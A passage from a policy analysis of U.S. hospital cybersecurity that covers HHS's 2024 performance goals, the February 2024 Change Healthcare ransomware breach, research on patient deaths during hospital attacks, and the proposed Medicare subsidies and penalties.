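2. Ask Congress for money to help hospitals meet the goals and for authority to impose financial consequences later.
3. Strengthen enforcement across HHS, with new requirements in Medicare, Medicaid and the HIPAA Security Rule.
4. Expand a "one-stop shop" where health care organizations could get technical help from the government.

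The second step involved two programs. One would give hospitals with few resources money up front for the essential goals, and the other would encourage all hospitals to invest in the enhanced goals. But HHS wrote that "funding and voluntary goals alone will not drive the cyber-related behavioral change needed."

HHS therefore had a plan to combine money with enforcement more than two months before the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims. The attack may have made the plan more urgent.

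HHS could write the goals without Congress, and it did so within two months. But in November 2024, it was still seeking money for the other three steps (Smith, 2024, *HHS Needs Funding to Combat Healthcare-Related Cyberattacks*).

### The twenty goals

HHS published the cybersecurity performance goals on January 24, 2024. It adapted them from a list for all critical industries by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps companies and governments defend their networks. The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) was right to call the goals "currently" voluntary, because when HHS released them, its deputy secretary, Andrea Palm, said the department was looking to propose enforceable standards based on them (Barbella, 2024).

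The goal names in the tables below come from an HHS summary sheet (2024), and the descriptions are condensed from HHS's *HPH Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (HPH means Healthcare and Public Health). HHS did not specify a way to verify each goal, so the last column suggests the most direct one.

| Essential goal | What the hospital does | Most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigate known vulnerabilities | Fixes known flaws in systems that outsiders can reach from the internet | Test: scan those systems |
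| Email security | Reduces the risk from fake and fraudulent messages | Test: send harmless imitations |
| Multifactor authentication | Requires more than a password on accounts reachable from the internet | Test: try a password alone |
| Basic cybersecurity training | Teaches staff safer habits | Document: training records |
| Strong encryption | Encrypts sensitive data and network traffic | Test: inspect traffic and settings |
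| Revoke credentials for departing workforce members | Promptly closes the accounts of people who leave | Test: compare leavers with active accounts |
| Basic incident planning and preparedness | Prepares to respond to a serious attack and recover from it | Document: the plan |
| Unique credentials | Uses separate logins, so that unusual activity stands out and one stolen login opens less | Test: search for shared logins |
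| Separate user and privileged accounts | Gives administrators a second account for administrative work | Test: list the accounts with administrator rights |
| Vendor/supplier cybersecurity requirements | Assesses and reduces risks from outside products and services | Document: contracts and assessments |

| Enhanced goal | What the hospital does | Most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Lists all its devices and systems, including forgotten ones | Test: compare the list with a network scan |
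| Third party vulnerability disclosure | Learns quickly of flaws in vendors' products and responds | Document: procedures |
| Third party incident reporting | Learns quickly of breaches at vendors and responds | Document: procedures |
| Cybersecurity testing | Stages simulated attacks and shares the flaws it finds | Document: testers' reports |
| Cybersecurity mitigation | Acts quickly on the most important of those flaws | Test: repeat the simulated attack |
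| Detect and respond to relevant threats and tactics, techniques, and procedures | Watches computers and other devices for signs of an attack | Test: imitate an attack and see who notices |
| Network segmentation | Keeps critical systems on separate parts of the network | Test: try to cross between parts |
| Centralized log collection | Gathers records of activity from across the network | Test: create an event and look for it |
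| Centralized incident planning and preparedness | Updates its response plans and rehearses them | Document: plans and drill records |
| Configuration management | Sets up devices securely and consistently | Test: compare settings with the standard |

Trade groups had argued beforehand about which goals should count as essential because they expected federal funding to be tied to those goals, according to Ty Greenhalgh of the cybersecurity company Claroty, quoted in Healthcare IT News' *HHS proffers cyber performance goals to health systems*.

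### Where the goals interrupt an attack

HHS chose the goals partly based on its April 2023 study of hospital security, the *Hospital Cyber Resiliency Initiative* Landscape Analysis. The study divides a typical disruptive attack into seven stages. The attackers look for a weakness, gain a foothold, move to other machines, search for valuable systems, get administrator access, destroy the backups, and finally do the damage, usually by encrypting everything they can reach. Five defenses matter most for stopping or surviving such an attack.

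Multifactor authentication works at the second stage. An attacker who has bought or stolen an employee's password also needs a second proof of identity, such as a code from the employee's phone. Some attackers get past this by talking the employee into sharing the code, or by sending login requests until the employee gives in and approves one. The Landscape Analysis therefore recommends forms of authentication that resist these tricks, but the 2024 goal includes them only by cross-reference to CISA's list.

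Network segmentation makes the third stage harder. If billing computers can't connect to the laboratory's systems, an intruder in billing has to find another way to reach them. Separate privileged accounts help at the fifth stage. If an administrator reads email with an ordinary account and manages servers with another, clicking on a bad link doesn't give an intruder the account that controls the servers.

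Vendor requirements deal with intruders who come in through a supplier. In one survey that HHS cites, 47 percent of respondents reported a ransomware attack, and 46 percent of those blamed a third party. A hospital can restrict a supplier's connection to the few systems it needs and demand prompt notice of breaches. It can't do much about an attack that shuts down the supplier, except arrange a substitute in advance.

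Tested recovery is the last defense, needed when the others have failed. A university health network that was attacked in 2020 went 25 days without email and 40 without imaging. To shorten such outages, the Landscape Analysis recommends that hospitals keep backups that intruders cannot reach or alter, and practice restoring from them. But none of the 20 goals is specifically about backups. Recovery falls under the two planning goals, and only the enhanced one mentions drills. This gap is surprising because attackers deliberately target backups.

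Good backups also don't help when attackers steal records and threaten to publish them. Participants in an HHS roundtable at a federal conference in September 2026 said that attackers were turning from encrypting records to stealing them, partly because health care organizations had become better at restoring their data, according to National Law Review's *Federal Regulatory Views on Cybersecurity and AI Amidst a Growing Threat Landscape*.

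### How many hospitals already met them

The Landscape Analysis is the best baseline from before the goals. HHS and its industry partners based it on a 2022 CHIME survey of 377 hospitals, a second survey of 59 hospital organizations, and conversations with 20 hospitals. The surveys measured hospitals' use of an older set of recommended practices that largely overlaps with the goals.

The results depend heavily on how strict the question is:

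| Practice | Looser measure | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication | Over 90% of hospitals use it | It protects 84% of the private connections that staff use to log in remotely |
| Network segmentation | 88% have some form of it | 52% separate vendors' connections, and 50% separate their data centers |
| Known vulnerabilities | 89% scan for them at least quarterly | 53% have a written plan for fixing what they find |

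The two segmentation answers come from different surveys, so some of that gap may reflect who responded. Even so, many hospitals could honestly say they had segmented their networks while leaving an attacker plenty of room to move. About 81 percent had a program for managing privileged accounts, but only 49 percent said they managed supplier risk adequately.

These figures are probably too high. Hospitals volunteered for the surveys and graded themselves, and HHS acknowledged that both could bias the results. The figures also provide very little information about the hospitals HHS wanted to pay first. CHIME classed an organization as small if it owned one hospital, whatever its size, and the second survey included only four hospitals that were small by bed count. Two of those four used free or consumer email. In the conversations, security staff at smaller hospitals described thin or negative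 margins and said they had trouble keeping up with threats.

*Healthcare Cybersecurity Benchmarking Study 2025* (Low and Walker, 2025) measured coverage of the HHS goals directly. It surveyed 69 health care and insurance organizations between September and December 2024, and the answers were again self-reported. Organizations covered the essential goals better than the enhanced ones, except that coverage of the essential goal on vendor requirements was well below average. Network segmentation had the lowest coverage of all 20 goals. This agrees with the earlier study, but the two are not independent, because the 2025 study continues the series that supplied the earlier study's 59 organizations.

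The 2026 edition covered 54 organizations, according to Censinet's *2026 Healthcare Cybersecurity & AI Benchmarking Study Executive Summary* (2026). Censinet, which sells risk-management software and helps run the survey, has removed the module on the HHS goals from the 2027 edition to shorten the questionnaire. Hospitals' progress will be harder to track unless someone else starts measuring it.

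### What the goals might cost a small hospital

HHS did not estimate the cost of meeting the goals when it listed them, and the available figures give only a rough idea. In the HHS study, hospital organizations spent an average of 0.37 percent of their revenue on cybersecurity, while small hospitals spent 0.76 percent. At that rate, a hospital with $50 million in revenue would spend $380,000 a year. But only three or four small hospitals supplied figures, and the 0.76 percent covers all of their existing security spending. A hospital starting from almost nothing might spend more in its first year, while one that already has most of the practices in place would need to spend much less.

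The tighter HIPAA Security Rule that HHS proposed in December 2024 would make several of the practices compulsory, including multifactor authentication and segmentation. A White House adviser estimated that the rule would cost $9 billion nationally in the first year and $6 billion over the next four, according to Engadget's *Healthcare organizations in the US may soon get a cybersecurity overhaul*. That estimate covers the whole health care sector and includes duties that are not among the goals, so dividing it by the number of hospitals would not show what the goals would cost each hospital.

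The goals also vary widely in the time and money they require. Closing a former employee's account takes a few minutes, while segmentation can require large investments in infrastructure, as Low and Walker point out. HHS classed segmentation as an enhanced goal, so the concept paper's upfront money for poorer hospitals would not have covered it. That may have been sensible, since a hospital without multifactor authentication should probably add that first, but it left one of the most useful defenses against ransomware for later.

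Much of the expense is staff time. Fortified Health Security, which sells security services, found that its health care clients resolved only 6.4 percent of their identified risks in the first quarter of 2026, down from 23.3 percent a year earlier, according to TechTarget's *Healthcare struggles with risk remediation in first half of 2026*. The number of serious problems clients found also rose by about 60 percent in the first half of the year, but that explains only part of the drop, because the same number of repairs would still have produced a rate of around 15 percent. The company blamed staff shortages, which is plausible, although it has a commercial interest in saying so. A one-time grant would not pay for the staff time to fix these problems for long.

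### What an inspector could verify

The two tables classify 13 of the 20 goals as ones an inspector could test directly. The other seven depend mainly on documents, which are weaker evidence. A nurse whose records show she attended security training may still open a malicious attachment. For recovery, an inspector could go beyond the written plan by asking the hospital to restore an important system from backup and timing it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The hospital cyber crackdown explained*, the proposed HIPAA rule would require hospitals to restore critical systems within 72 hours, a standard the AHA opposes.

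Of the seven goals that depend on documents, three concern vendors, an area where hospitals report some of their weakest results. A hospital usually can't test a supplier's network itself, so it has to rely on the supplier's answers or on an outside auditor. HHS would in turn have to rely on the hospital's account of those answers.

HHS doesn't define what counts as meeting even the testable goals. It asks hospitals to "reduce risk" from email threats without saying by how much, and it links that goal to about 40 entries in a federal catalog of security controls. It asks for multifactor authentication "where safe and technically capable," which could let a hospital exempt an old system. This flexibility is harmless in voluntary advice, but to cut a hospital's payments, CMS would need to define which accounts are covered, how many flaws are too many, and which excuses it accepts.

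Testing also has drawbacks. Scans have disrupted older medical devices and affected patient care, according to the HHS study, so an inspector can't simply test everything. The results also apply only to the day of the test. Still, a surprise test of a few important systems would reveal more than a signed statement, especially if hospitals didn't know which systems the inspector would choose.

So far HHS has relied on questionnaires. In March 2026, it added a cybersecurity module to a free risk-assessment tool for health care organizations (Help Net Security, *New cyber module strengthens risk planning for health organizations*, 2026). Users answer questions about their own policies and practices, and the module scores the answers against the goals. This can help a hospital that wants to find its weak points, but penalties based on these answers would have the same weakness as attestation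 under HITECH.

HHS appears not to have revised the goals since publishing them. In 2024 it described them as adaptable to new threats, but its website still listed the same 20 goals in May 2026.

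## February 2024: the Change Healthcare breach

On February 21, 2024, four weeks after HHS published the goals, criminals encrypted the systems of Change Healthcare, a company that processed medical claims for much of the country. They had first logged in through a system that lacked multifactor authentication. Requiring multifactor authentication was one of the ten essential goals, so the breach supports HHS's choice of practices. But a plan to pay and penalize hospitals would not have applied to Change, which was not a hospital.

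### The company between hospitals and insurers

Change was a claims clearinghouse, among other things. When a hospital treats an insured patient, it has to confirm the patient's coverage, sometimes get the insurer's approval for the treatment, send a bill in a form the insurer accepts, and collect the payment. The hospital sends its requests and bills to a clearinghouse, which converts them and passes them on, so the hospital doesn't need a separate connection to every insurer. Pharmacies use similar connections to find out what an insurer will pay while the customer waits.

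Change handled 15 billion transactions a year and one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey*. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned* instead reports 15 billion claims, or nearly 40 percent of the national total. The AHA's wording is more plausible, because 15 billion claims would mean more than 40 a year per American, and one claim can involve several transactions. Change's share also varied by service, and it processed only about 6 percent of all payments to providers.

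A hospital that wasn't a Change customer could still depend on it, because the hospital's insurers might receive their claims through Change. One senator said the attack had affected every community health center in Texas, either because the center used Change or because its insurers did. Changing clearinghouses was also hard. In a March 2024 AHA survey, 67 percent of hospitals called it difficult or very difficult, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*.

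UnitedHealth Group, which owns the country's largest private health insurer, completed its purchase of Change in October 2022. Change was about 40 years old and had built new networks and products on top of old ones. UnitedHealth was still modernizing them when the attackers got in 16 months later.

### Nine days inside the network

The fullest public account comes from UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, who testified before the Senate Finance Committee on May 1, 2024. According to his written statement, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*, the criminals used stolen credentials on February 12 to enter a Citrix portal that gave staff remote access to their work computers. The portal lacked multi-factor authentication.

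From there the attackers moved to other systems. UnitedHealth Group's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty* adds that they raised their level of access until they reached the Active Directory server, which manages accounts across the company. They copied patient data between February 17 and 20. UnitedHealth did not discover them until they launched ransomware on the morning of February 21.

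UnitedHealth did not know how the attackers had got in, so it cut Change's data centers off from everyone else, which caused much of the disruption. Witty defended the decision, saying that it kept the attack from spreading and that there was no evidence the attack had reached any system outside Change. The decision was probably right, since hospitals, pharmacies and insurers were all connected to Change.

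A group calling itself ALPHV or BlackCat claimed responsibility. UnitedHealth paid it $22 million in bitcoin, a decision Witty said was his own. The payment did not guarantee that the data would stay private. Someone posted 22 screenshots, apparently of stolen files, on the dark web, where they stayed up for about a week. When a House committee asked Witty whether the attackers had kept copies, he said he could not rule it out.

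Recovery was slow because UnitedHealth rebuilt Change's systems on a separate network instead of cleaning the old ones. It restored data from backups made before the attack, scanned each service with tools from at least two vendors, and issued about 11,000 clean devices to staff and contractors. Change had kept duplicate servers in separate data centers, but this mainly protects against equipment failure, since an intruder who can reach both copies can encrypt both.

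By March 7, 99 percent of pharmacies could process claims again. Medical claims were flowing at nearly normal levels by May 1, though partly because providers had switched to other companies. Change's own payment processing was still at 86 percent of its earlier volume.

Most of these details come from UnitedHealth, which had reason to present itself well. In a letter that October, Senator Ron Wyden, who chaired the Finance Committee, complained that the company had not satisfactorily answered his questions about its security (Wyden, 2024). UnitedHealth's admission about the missing authentication is easier to believe because it was embarrassing.

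### The people affected and the money

The official count of people whose data the attackers took rose for more than a year. In May 2024, Witty guessed that it was "maybe a third" of Americans. Change's first report to HHS, that July, listed 500 people, a placeholder that is the smallest number HHS lists publicly. According to HIPAA Journal, the count on the HHS breach portal had reached 192.7 million by August 2025, which is more than half the U.S. population.

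Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*, from May 2024, estimated that the breach would reduce UnitedHealth's profit that year by up to $1.6 billion. This was an early estimate, made while UnitedHealth was still restoring services and before it had notified the people affected.

The American Hospital Association surveyed hospitals between March 9 and 12, when the disruption was near its worst. *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals' Finances* reports that 94 percent of respondents had suffered financially, and more than half called the impact significant or serious. Cash flow had suffered at 82 percent, and nearly 60 percent of those hospitals estimated the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more (American Hospital Association, 2024). Much of this money was delayed rather than lost, but hospitals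 still had to pay their staff while they waited.

The survey went to all US hospitals, and nearly 1,000 responded. MedPAC's counts of general and critical access hospitals total about 4,500, so the response rate was at most about 22 percent, and lower if the survey also went to psychiatric and other specialty hospitals. Hospitals in trouble had more reason to respond, and the AHA was seeking help for its members at the time, so 94 percent is probably too high for hospitals in general. Still, the breach affected more than 900 hospitals, even if it affected none of those that didn't respond.

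The effect on patients is harder to judge. In the AHA survey, 74 percent of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care. CHIME asked its member executives to rate the effect instead, and the answers were milder. Becker's Hospital Review's *How the Change Healthcare hack affected patient care* gives the results:

| Effect on patient care | Share of CHIME respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
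| Somewhat | 40% |
| Moderate | 25% |
| Very significant | 15% |
| Extreme | 5% |

Most of these executives reported some effect, but only a fifth chose one of the top two ratings. The examples given to Congress included patients who couldn't fill prescriptions or had to pay full price, and patients looking for a way to afford chemotherapy drugs.

UnitedHealth and the government both advanced money to providers. By April 26, UnitedHealth had provided more than $6.5 billion in early payments and interest-free loans, and by May 15 the total was about $7 billion. About a third went to hospitals and health centers that serve many poor patients. More than 14,000 providers, counted by taxpayer number, accepted an average of over $500,000 each. They had 45 business days to repay it once their claims were back to normal.

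The available figure for federal help comes from a weaker source. An editor's note in SANS's *AHA Survey* (2024), a newsletter item from a cybersecurity training company, put advance payments from Medicare and Medicaid at $2.5 billion by March 20. Providers also had to settle these advances later.

The advances eased providers' cash shortages but did not cover the cost of extra staff time or of switching clearinghouses. Some providers also had trouble getting the advances. Witty admitted that UnitedHealth's first estimates of what providers needed were too low, because it could not see the claims they sent to other insurers. One senator described small practices in Louisiana that got loans only after appealing a refusal, and another described a Texas health center that closed its dental service to stay open.

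### Deaths during attacks on hospitals

The best evidence that ransomware kills patients comes from attacks on hospitals themselves, not from the Change breach. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of these attacks to Medicare claims. Among patients already in the hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38 percent, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

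*Hacked to Pieces*, an earlier working paper by the same researchers, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, explains the design in detail. They found 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021 that affected 163 hospitals. Hospitals under attack send ambulances elsewhere, so patients who arrive during an attack may differ from usual patients. The researchers therefore focused on patients already hospitalized on the day staff discovered the attack, and compared them with patients who had left in the previous five weeks.

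That comparison alone would be misleading, because people who are still in the hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the difference between the same two groups of patients at hospitals that were not under attack. This is difference-in-differences, the method Adler-Milstein and Jha used for electronic records. Here it assumes that the timing of an attack is unrelated to how sick the patients are. That seems reasonable, and nothing the researchers could observe about the hospitals consistently predicted when an attack would happen.

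The working paper's results depended on which hospitals were used for comparison. The attacks raised the death rate by 0.77 percentage points compared with other hospitals in the same state, with about a 7 percent chance of a difference at least that large if attacks had no effect. The increase was 1.2 points compared with hospitals that were attacked later, or 12 more deaths for every 1,000 patients already admitted. The second comparison is probably better, since attacked hospitals tend to be larger and more urban. Neprash and colleagues also use hospitals attacked later for comparison in the appendix to the published version.

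Puzzlingly, the working paper found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients may have died in the hospital who would otherwise have died soon after leaving it, or the effect may have been too small to detect over the longer period. The evidence for harm is still fairly strong, particularly because the estimates were larger for attacks in which hospitals diverted ambulances or delayed care. It's less certain how many of the deaths would have happened within weeks anyway.

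The same paper supports the idea that hospitals bear too little of the harm from attacks to invest enough in security on their own. It estimates that an attack costs the average hospital about $1.5 million in revenue, or 0.66 percent of a year's total. About 4 percent of hospitals suffered an attack during the six years, so the average hospital could expect to lose around $10,000 in revenue a year. The true private loss is larger, since this figure leaves out repairs, ransoms and lawsuits, and the database surely missed some attacks. But even if the loss were ten times as large, hospitals would have little financial reason to spend several hundred thousand dollars a year on security.

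These death rates don't apply to the Change breach. In the attacks studied, doctors lost access to records, scans and other systems inside the hospital. During the Change outage those systems kept working, and patients were at risk mainly because prescriptions, approvals and payments were late. Those delays could also have killed patients, but estimating how many would take a separate study.

### The right practice at the wrong organization

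Multifactor authentication would probably have stopped the login on February 12, but the attackers might have found another way in. They were skilled enough to take over the server that controlled the company's accounts.

The later stages involved other goals, some of which HHS had classed as enhanced:

| What happened at Change | Most relevant HHS goal | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers logged in with stolen credentials | Multifactor authentication | Essential |
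| They moved from the portal to other systems | Network segmentation | Enhanced |
| They raised their access until they reached the account server | Separate user and privileged accounts | Essential |
| Nobody noticed them for nine days | Detect and respond to relevant threats | Enhanced |
| Recovery took months | Incident planning and preparedness | Both |

A company that met only the essential goals could still have missed an intruder for nine days. But multifactor authentication might have prevented all the later stages of the attack, so HHS was right to put it first.

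UnitedHealth could clearly have afforded to secure the portal without a subsidy. The company spent about $300 million a year on security and employed more than 1,300 security staff. Wyden put its annual revenue at $324 billion, according to HealthLeaders. Its security budget was therefore about 0.1 percent of revenue, against an average of 0.37 percent in HHS's study of hospitals. The comparison is rough, because much of an insurer's revenue passes through to providers.

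UnitedHealth's policy already required multifactor authentication on systems that outsiders could reach, and so did Change's. Senators asked whether the portal had violated the policy or old servers were exempt. The company replied only that this was an old Change server and that its staff had been working to bring it up to standard. Wyden asked Witty why authentication had not come first after the purchase, and Witty answered that Change had needed extensive modernization (SC Media). According to a senator's follow-up question, Witty also said at the hearing that all of the company's external services now had multifactor authentication. The company had apparently finished within ten weeks of the attack what it had not finished in the previous 16 months. This suggests that the work had been delayed because it was a low priority, not because the company lacked money or technology.

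The adoption condition does not describe this case well. It treats adoption as one decision by managers who know whether their organization has the practice. At UnitedHealth, managers had made the decision, but staff had not carried it out everywhere. A larger penalty would have helped only if it had made the company look harder for the systems it had missed.

Attestation might not have revealed the gap either, since an executive could have honestly believed that the company followed its written policy. UnitedHealth had certifications under HITRUST, a private security standard, for certain Change systems, but these outside reviews did not prevent the breach. When senators asked whether the audits had found the missing authentication, the company described the certifications without answering the question. Wyden later demanded the audit reports, according to the Senate Finance Committee's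 *Wyden Demands Copies of Independent Audit Reports, Answers from UnitedHealth* (2024). The reports could show whether the auditors never examined the portal, examined it and missed the problem, or reported the problem to managers who did not fix it in time. A tester who tried to log in to every portal with only a password would have found the missing authentication.

HHS's plan would not have applied directly to Change, because both the subsidies and the penalty were for hospitals. Medicare did pay Change's owner, UnitedHealth, to run private Medicare plans, which have more members than any competitor's. Congress could in principle have attached security conditions to those payments, but they would have covered Change only because an insurer happened to own the clearinghouse, and only after UnitedHealth bought it in October 2022.

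HHS already had authority over Change, because the HIPAA Security Rule applies to clearinghouses. After the attack, it opened investigations of Change and UnitedHealth, according to its FAQ. Since the rule does not name multifactor authentication, investigators would have to show that leaving the portal without it was unreasonable. UnitedHealth's policy would help them show this. But an investigation after a breach comes too late to protect the people whose data the attackers took. An explicit mandate for multifactor authentication, along with inspections, would have suited a company like Change better.

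UnitedHealth endorsed mandatory minimum standards, including multifactor authentication for remote access, and asked for funding to help small providers meet them. The standards would have cost the company little, since its policies already required multifactor authentication. Still, it sensibly distinguished organizations that need money to comply from those that need only a mandate.

### Whether hospitals could have demanded better

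The hospital plan might still have affected Change indirectly, because one of the essential goals is for hospitals to assess and reduce the risks from their vendors. If thousands of hospitals had needed to meet that goal to keep their full Medicare payments, they might all have demanded proof of good security from their clearinghouse.

Without that common pressure, a single hospital had little influence over Change. Most hospitals found it difficult to switch clearinghouses even during the outage, and losing one small customer would hardly have affected Change. A hospital that did switch would still have depended on Change if its insurers kept using it.

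A hospital that asked Change about its security would have received reassuring answers. Change could have supplied a policy requiring multifactor authentication, HITRUST certifications for some of its systems, and evidence of regular outside assessments. To learn more, the hospital would have needed a contract entitling it to the results of an independent test of every Change system that outsiders could reach, and few hospitals could have negotiated that alone.

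A Medicare penalty could have made such contracts normal by giving all hospitals the same reason to insist on them. HHS would have had to specify the test, since otherwise each hospital would have sent its own questionnaire and accepted the reply. If a vendor refused and CMS cut the hospital's payments, CMS would have punished the hospital for the conduct of a company it could not easily replace. If CMS instead excused any hospital that had asked, the vendor could have refused without its customers losing any payments. Regulating the few large vendors directly would avoid this problem and require far fewer inspections than checking thousands of hospitals' contracts.

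Hospitals could do more about the outage than about the theft. A hospital with a second clearinghouse ready could have sent its claims through it on February 22, and UnitedHealth now encourages its clients to have at least two alternatives. A second connection costs money to set up and test, so a subsidy could reasonably pay for it at a poor hospital. The connection would not protect the records that Change already held, and sending claims through a second company would give attackers another place to steal patient data.

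## March 2024: what the budget proposal would have paid hospitals and taken from them

President Biden released his budget request for fiscal year 2025 on March 11, 2024, less than three weeks after the attack on Change Healthcare. The request specified amounts and dates for the plan HHS had outlined in its December 2023 concept paper.

### The schedule

The Healthcare Financial Management Association's *Highlights of the Administration's FY 2025 Budget* sets out the proposal's terms, based on HHS's summary of the budget request. Federal fiscal years start in October, so the first money would have become available in October 2026 and the first cuts two years later.

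| Fiscal years | Money offered | Largest cut for most hospitals | Largest cut for critical access hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 and 2028 | $800 million to about 2,000 high-needs hospitals, for essential practices | None | None |
| 2029 and 2030 | $500 million to all hospitals, for enhanced practices | The whole market basket increase | 1% of payments |
| 2031 onward | None | The whole increase, plus 1% of the base payment | 1% of payments |

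The essential and enhanced practices were apparently the two groups of goals that HHS had published in January. According to the finance association, every hospital would have needed the enhanced practices as well by 2031. Healthcare Dive reported instead that CMS could choose which enhanced practices to require from that year. The difference could have been expensive for hospitals, since the enhanced goals include network segmentation.

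The 1 percent cap for critical access hospitals included any penalty for failing to use electronic records, so a hospital already losing the full 1 percent for that failure would have lost nothing more for poor security.

All the money was to come from the Hospital Insurance Trust Fund, which pays for Medicare inpatient care. The fund could easily have afforded it, because $400 million a year is about a tenth of 1 percent of the $439 billion the fund was projected to pay out in 2025. The request classed the money as mandatory spending, so Congress would have had to approve it only once rather than every year, and hospitals could have relied on it more than on an annual grant.

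HHS did not publish exact criteria for a high-needs hospital. CHIME's *Cybersecurity Incentives and Penalties Under Consideration by Policymakers* (2024) tried to reconstruct HHS's figure of 2,000 such hospitals and found 1,977 open hospitals in Medicare's categories for rural hospitals, but could not tell whether HHS had counted the same way. If it had, city hospitals with many poor patients would have received nothing in the first round. Including them would have meant either exceeding 2,000 hospitals or leaving out some rural ones.

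CHIME also could not tell whether CMS would create a new program or add security to the existing one for electronic records. Health secretary Xavier Becerra said the penalties could come from Congress or from HHS's own rules, depending on how quickly Congress could move. The subsidy required Congress to act, but CMS could probably have added security requirements on its own to the electronic-records program, which already had a penalty. CMS said that spring it would consider how the program could promote cybersecurity. HHS might then have ended up with a penalty and no subsidy, which would leave a poor hospital willing to adopt the practices but unable to pay for them.

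The timing was also tighter than it appears. Under the electronic-records program, CMS generally based each year's cut on what a hospital had done two years before. If it had done the same here, it would have based the 2029 cuts on hospitals' security in 2027, when the first round of money was still going out. A hospital that received its share in 2028 could have spent it as HHS wanted and still lost its increase the next year. Congress could have fixed this by setting a later assessment date, but the published terms did not include one.

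### What one hospital could gain or lose

Divided equally among 2,000 hospitals, the first round's $800 million would have given each $400,000 over two years. MedPAC's counts of general and critical access hospitals add up to about 4,465, so the second round's $500 million would have averaged $112,000 each, also over two years.

The penalties were far larger. Take a hypothetical hospital that receives $40 million a year from Medicare for inpatient care, a little more than the average, and assume a market basket increase of 3 percent. That is a slightly cautious assumption, because CMS forecast 3.2 percent for fiscal year 2027 and, according to Holland & Knight (2025), used the same figure when it proposed its 2026 rates. Without the essential practices, this hospital could lose:

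- 3 percent of $40 million, or $1.2 million a year, in 2029 and 2030
- a further 1 percent, for a total of $1.6 million a year, from 2031

If the hospital never complied, it could lose $8.8 million by the end of 2034, assuming its payments stay at $40 million and each cut lasts one year, as the existing Medicare cuts do.

Unlike HITECH, which relied mainly on its subsidy, the 2024 proposal relied mainly on its penalty and used the subsidy to help poor hospitals prepare for it. Under HITECH, the hospital in the earlier example, with $20 million in Medicare inpatient payments, could collect $3.75 million for adopting electronic records and would lose $375,000 a year once the penalty reached its full size. Under the 2024 proposal, the same hospital would have received about $400,000 if it counted as high-needs, and could have lost $600,000 in the first year of cuts alone.

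The penalty for critical access hospitals would have been mild. One that receives $10 million a year from Medicare could have lost at most $100,000 a year.

### Whether the money would have covered the cost

There is no good estimate of what it would cost a hospital to meet the ten essential goals, but a few figures can be compared with the $400,000.

The lowest estimate comes from Microsoft, which assessed more than 250 rural hospitals through a program that offers them help with security. It estimated that fixing basic risks would cost $30,000 to $40,000 per hospital, or $70 million to $75 million for all of the country's roughly 2,100 rural hospitals, according to The Record's *Rural hospitals in US need to invest at least $70 million*. The average first-round subsidy would have been at least ten times the per-hospital estimate. But "basic risks" may cover less than HHS's essential goals,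 and Microsoft sells security products, so it has some interest in making the problem look affordable.

The security spending of small hospitals in HHS's study implies a higher figure of $380,000 a year for a hospital with $50 million in revenue. The subsidy would have raised that spending by about half for two years and then stopped. That is enough to set up multifactor authentication, clean up old accounts and pay a consultant to write an incident plan, but not to keep an extra security specialist on staff after 2028.

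CHIME asked its members whether they could meet all 20 goals without federal help. A third said yes, 27 percent said no, and 40 percent were unsure. The question covered essential and enhanced goals together, so more members could presumably have met the essential goals alone. Still, the survey suggests HHS was right that a large minority of hospitals needed money and that many did not.

The penalty alone would probably have given most larger hospitals enough reason to comply. Medicare inpatient payments make up roughly 8 percent of an average hospital's revenue, judging from MedPAC's figures, so the hospital with $40 million in such payments has around $500 million in revenue. If it spends the average 0.37 percent of revenue on security, its security budget is about $1.85 million a year. A cut of $1.2 million is nearly two thirds of that budget. Meeting the remaining essential goals should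 cost much less than the cut, because most hospitals of that size already follow many of these practices.

The incentive was weaker for critical access hospitals. If the security work costs what Microsoft estimates, the threat of losing $100,000 a year is enough to justify doing it. If the work requires another full-time employee, a hospital might reasonably prefer to take the cut, although Medicare would cover part of the salary. HHS had good reason not to threaten small rural hospitals with large losses, but that left it relying on the subsidy and on managers who already wanted better security.

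### The budget showed no income from penalties

The Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2025* estimates that the hospital cybersecurity proposal would cost $412 million in each of 2027 and 2028, $262 million in each of 2029 and 2030, and nothing afterwards. The ten-year total is $1,348 million.

The estimated cost is $48 million more than the $1,300 million in payments to hospitals. If HHS spread the payments evenly, the difference is exactly $12 million in each of the four years, which looks like the cost of running the program. If penalties had been expected to bring in money, the total would have been lower, and the years from 2031 would have shown savings.

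Medicare and its patients pay general hospitals about $105 billion a year for inpatient care at base rates. If hospitals receiving 1 percent of that money had failed every year and taken the full cut, Medicare would have saved about $230 million by the end of 2034. If that share had been about 6 percent, the penalties would have covered the cost of the whole program.

Neither the budget office nor HHS explained the missing savings, so any explanation is an inference. The administration may have expected nearly every hospital to comply by 2029, which would have been optimistic given how many hospitals told CHIME that they couldn't meet the goals without help or weren't sure whether they could. Or it may have expected CMS to enforce the penalties gently, which the terms allowed because they set only the maximum cut a hospital could face.

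It's also possible that nobody tried to estimate the savings. The same budget proposed a 2 percent payment cut for nursing facilities that submit inaccurate data and fines of up to $1 million for the worst violations in nursing homes. The finance association lists both as budget neutral. But the budget office did count $35 million over ten years from new fines for violating the rules on mental health coverage, so penalties weren't always treated as neutral. The zero probably reflects a default assumption that regulated organizations comply, and it is weak evidence about what HHS expected hospitals to do.

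Leaving the money out of the budget counts against a suspicion hospitals might have had, that the plan was a Medicare cut disguised as a security policy. An administration that wanted the money would normally have included it.

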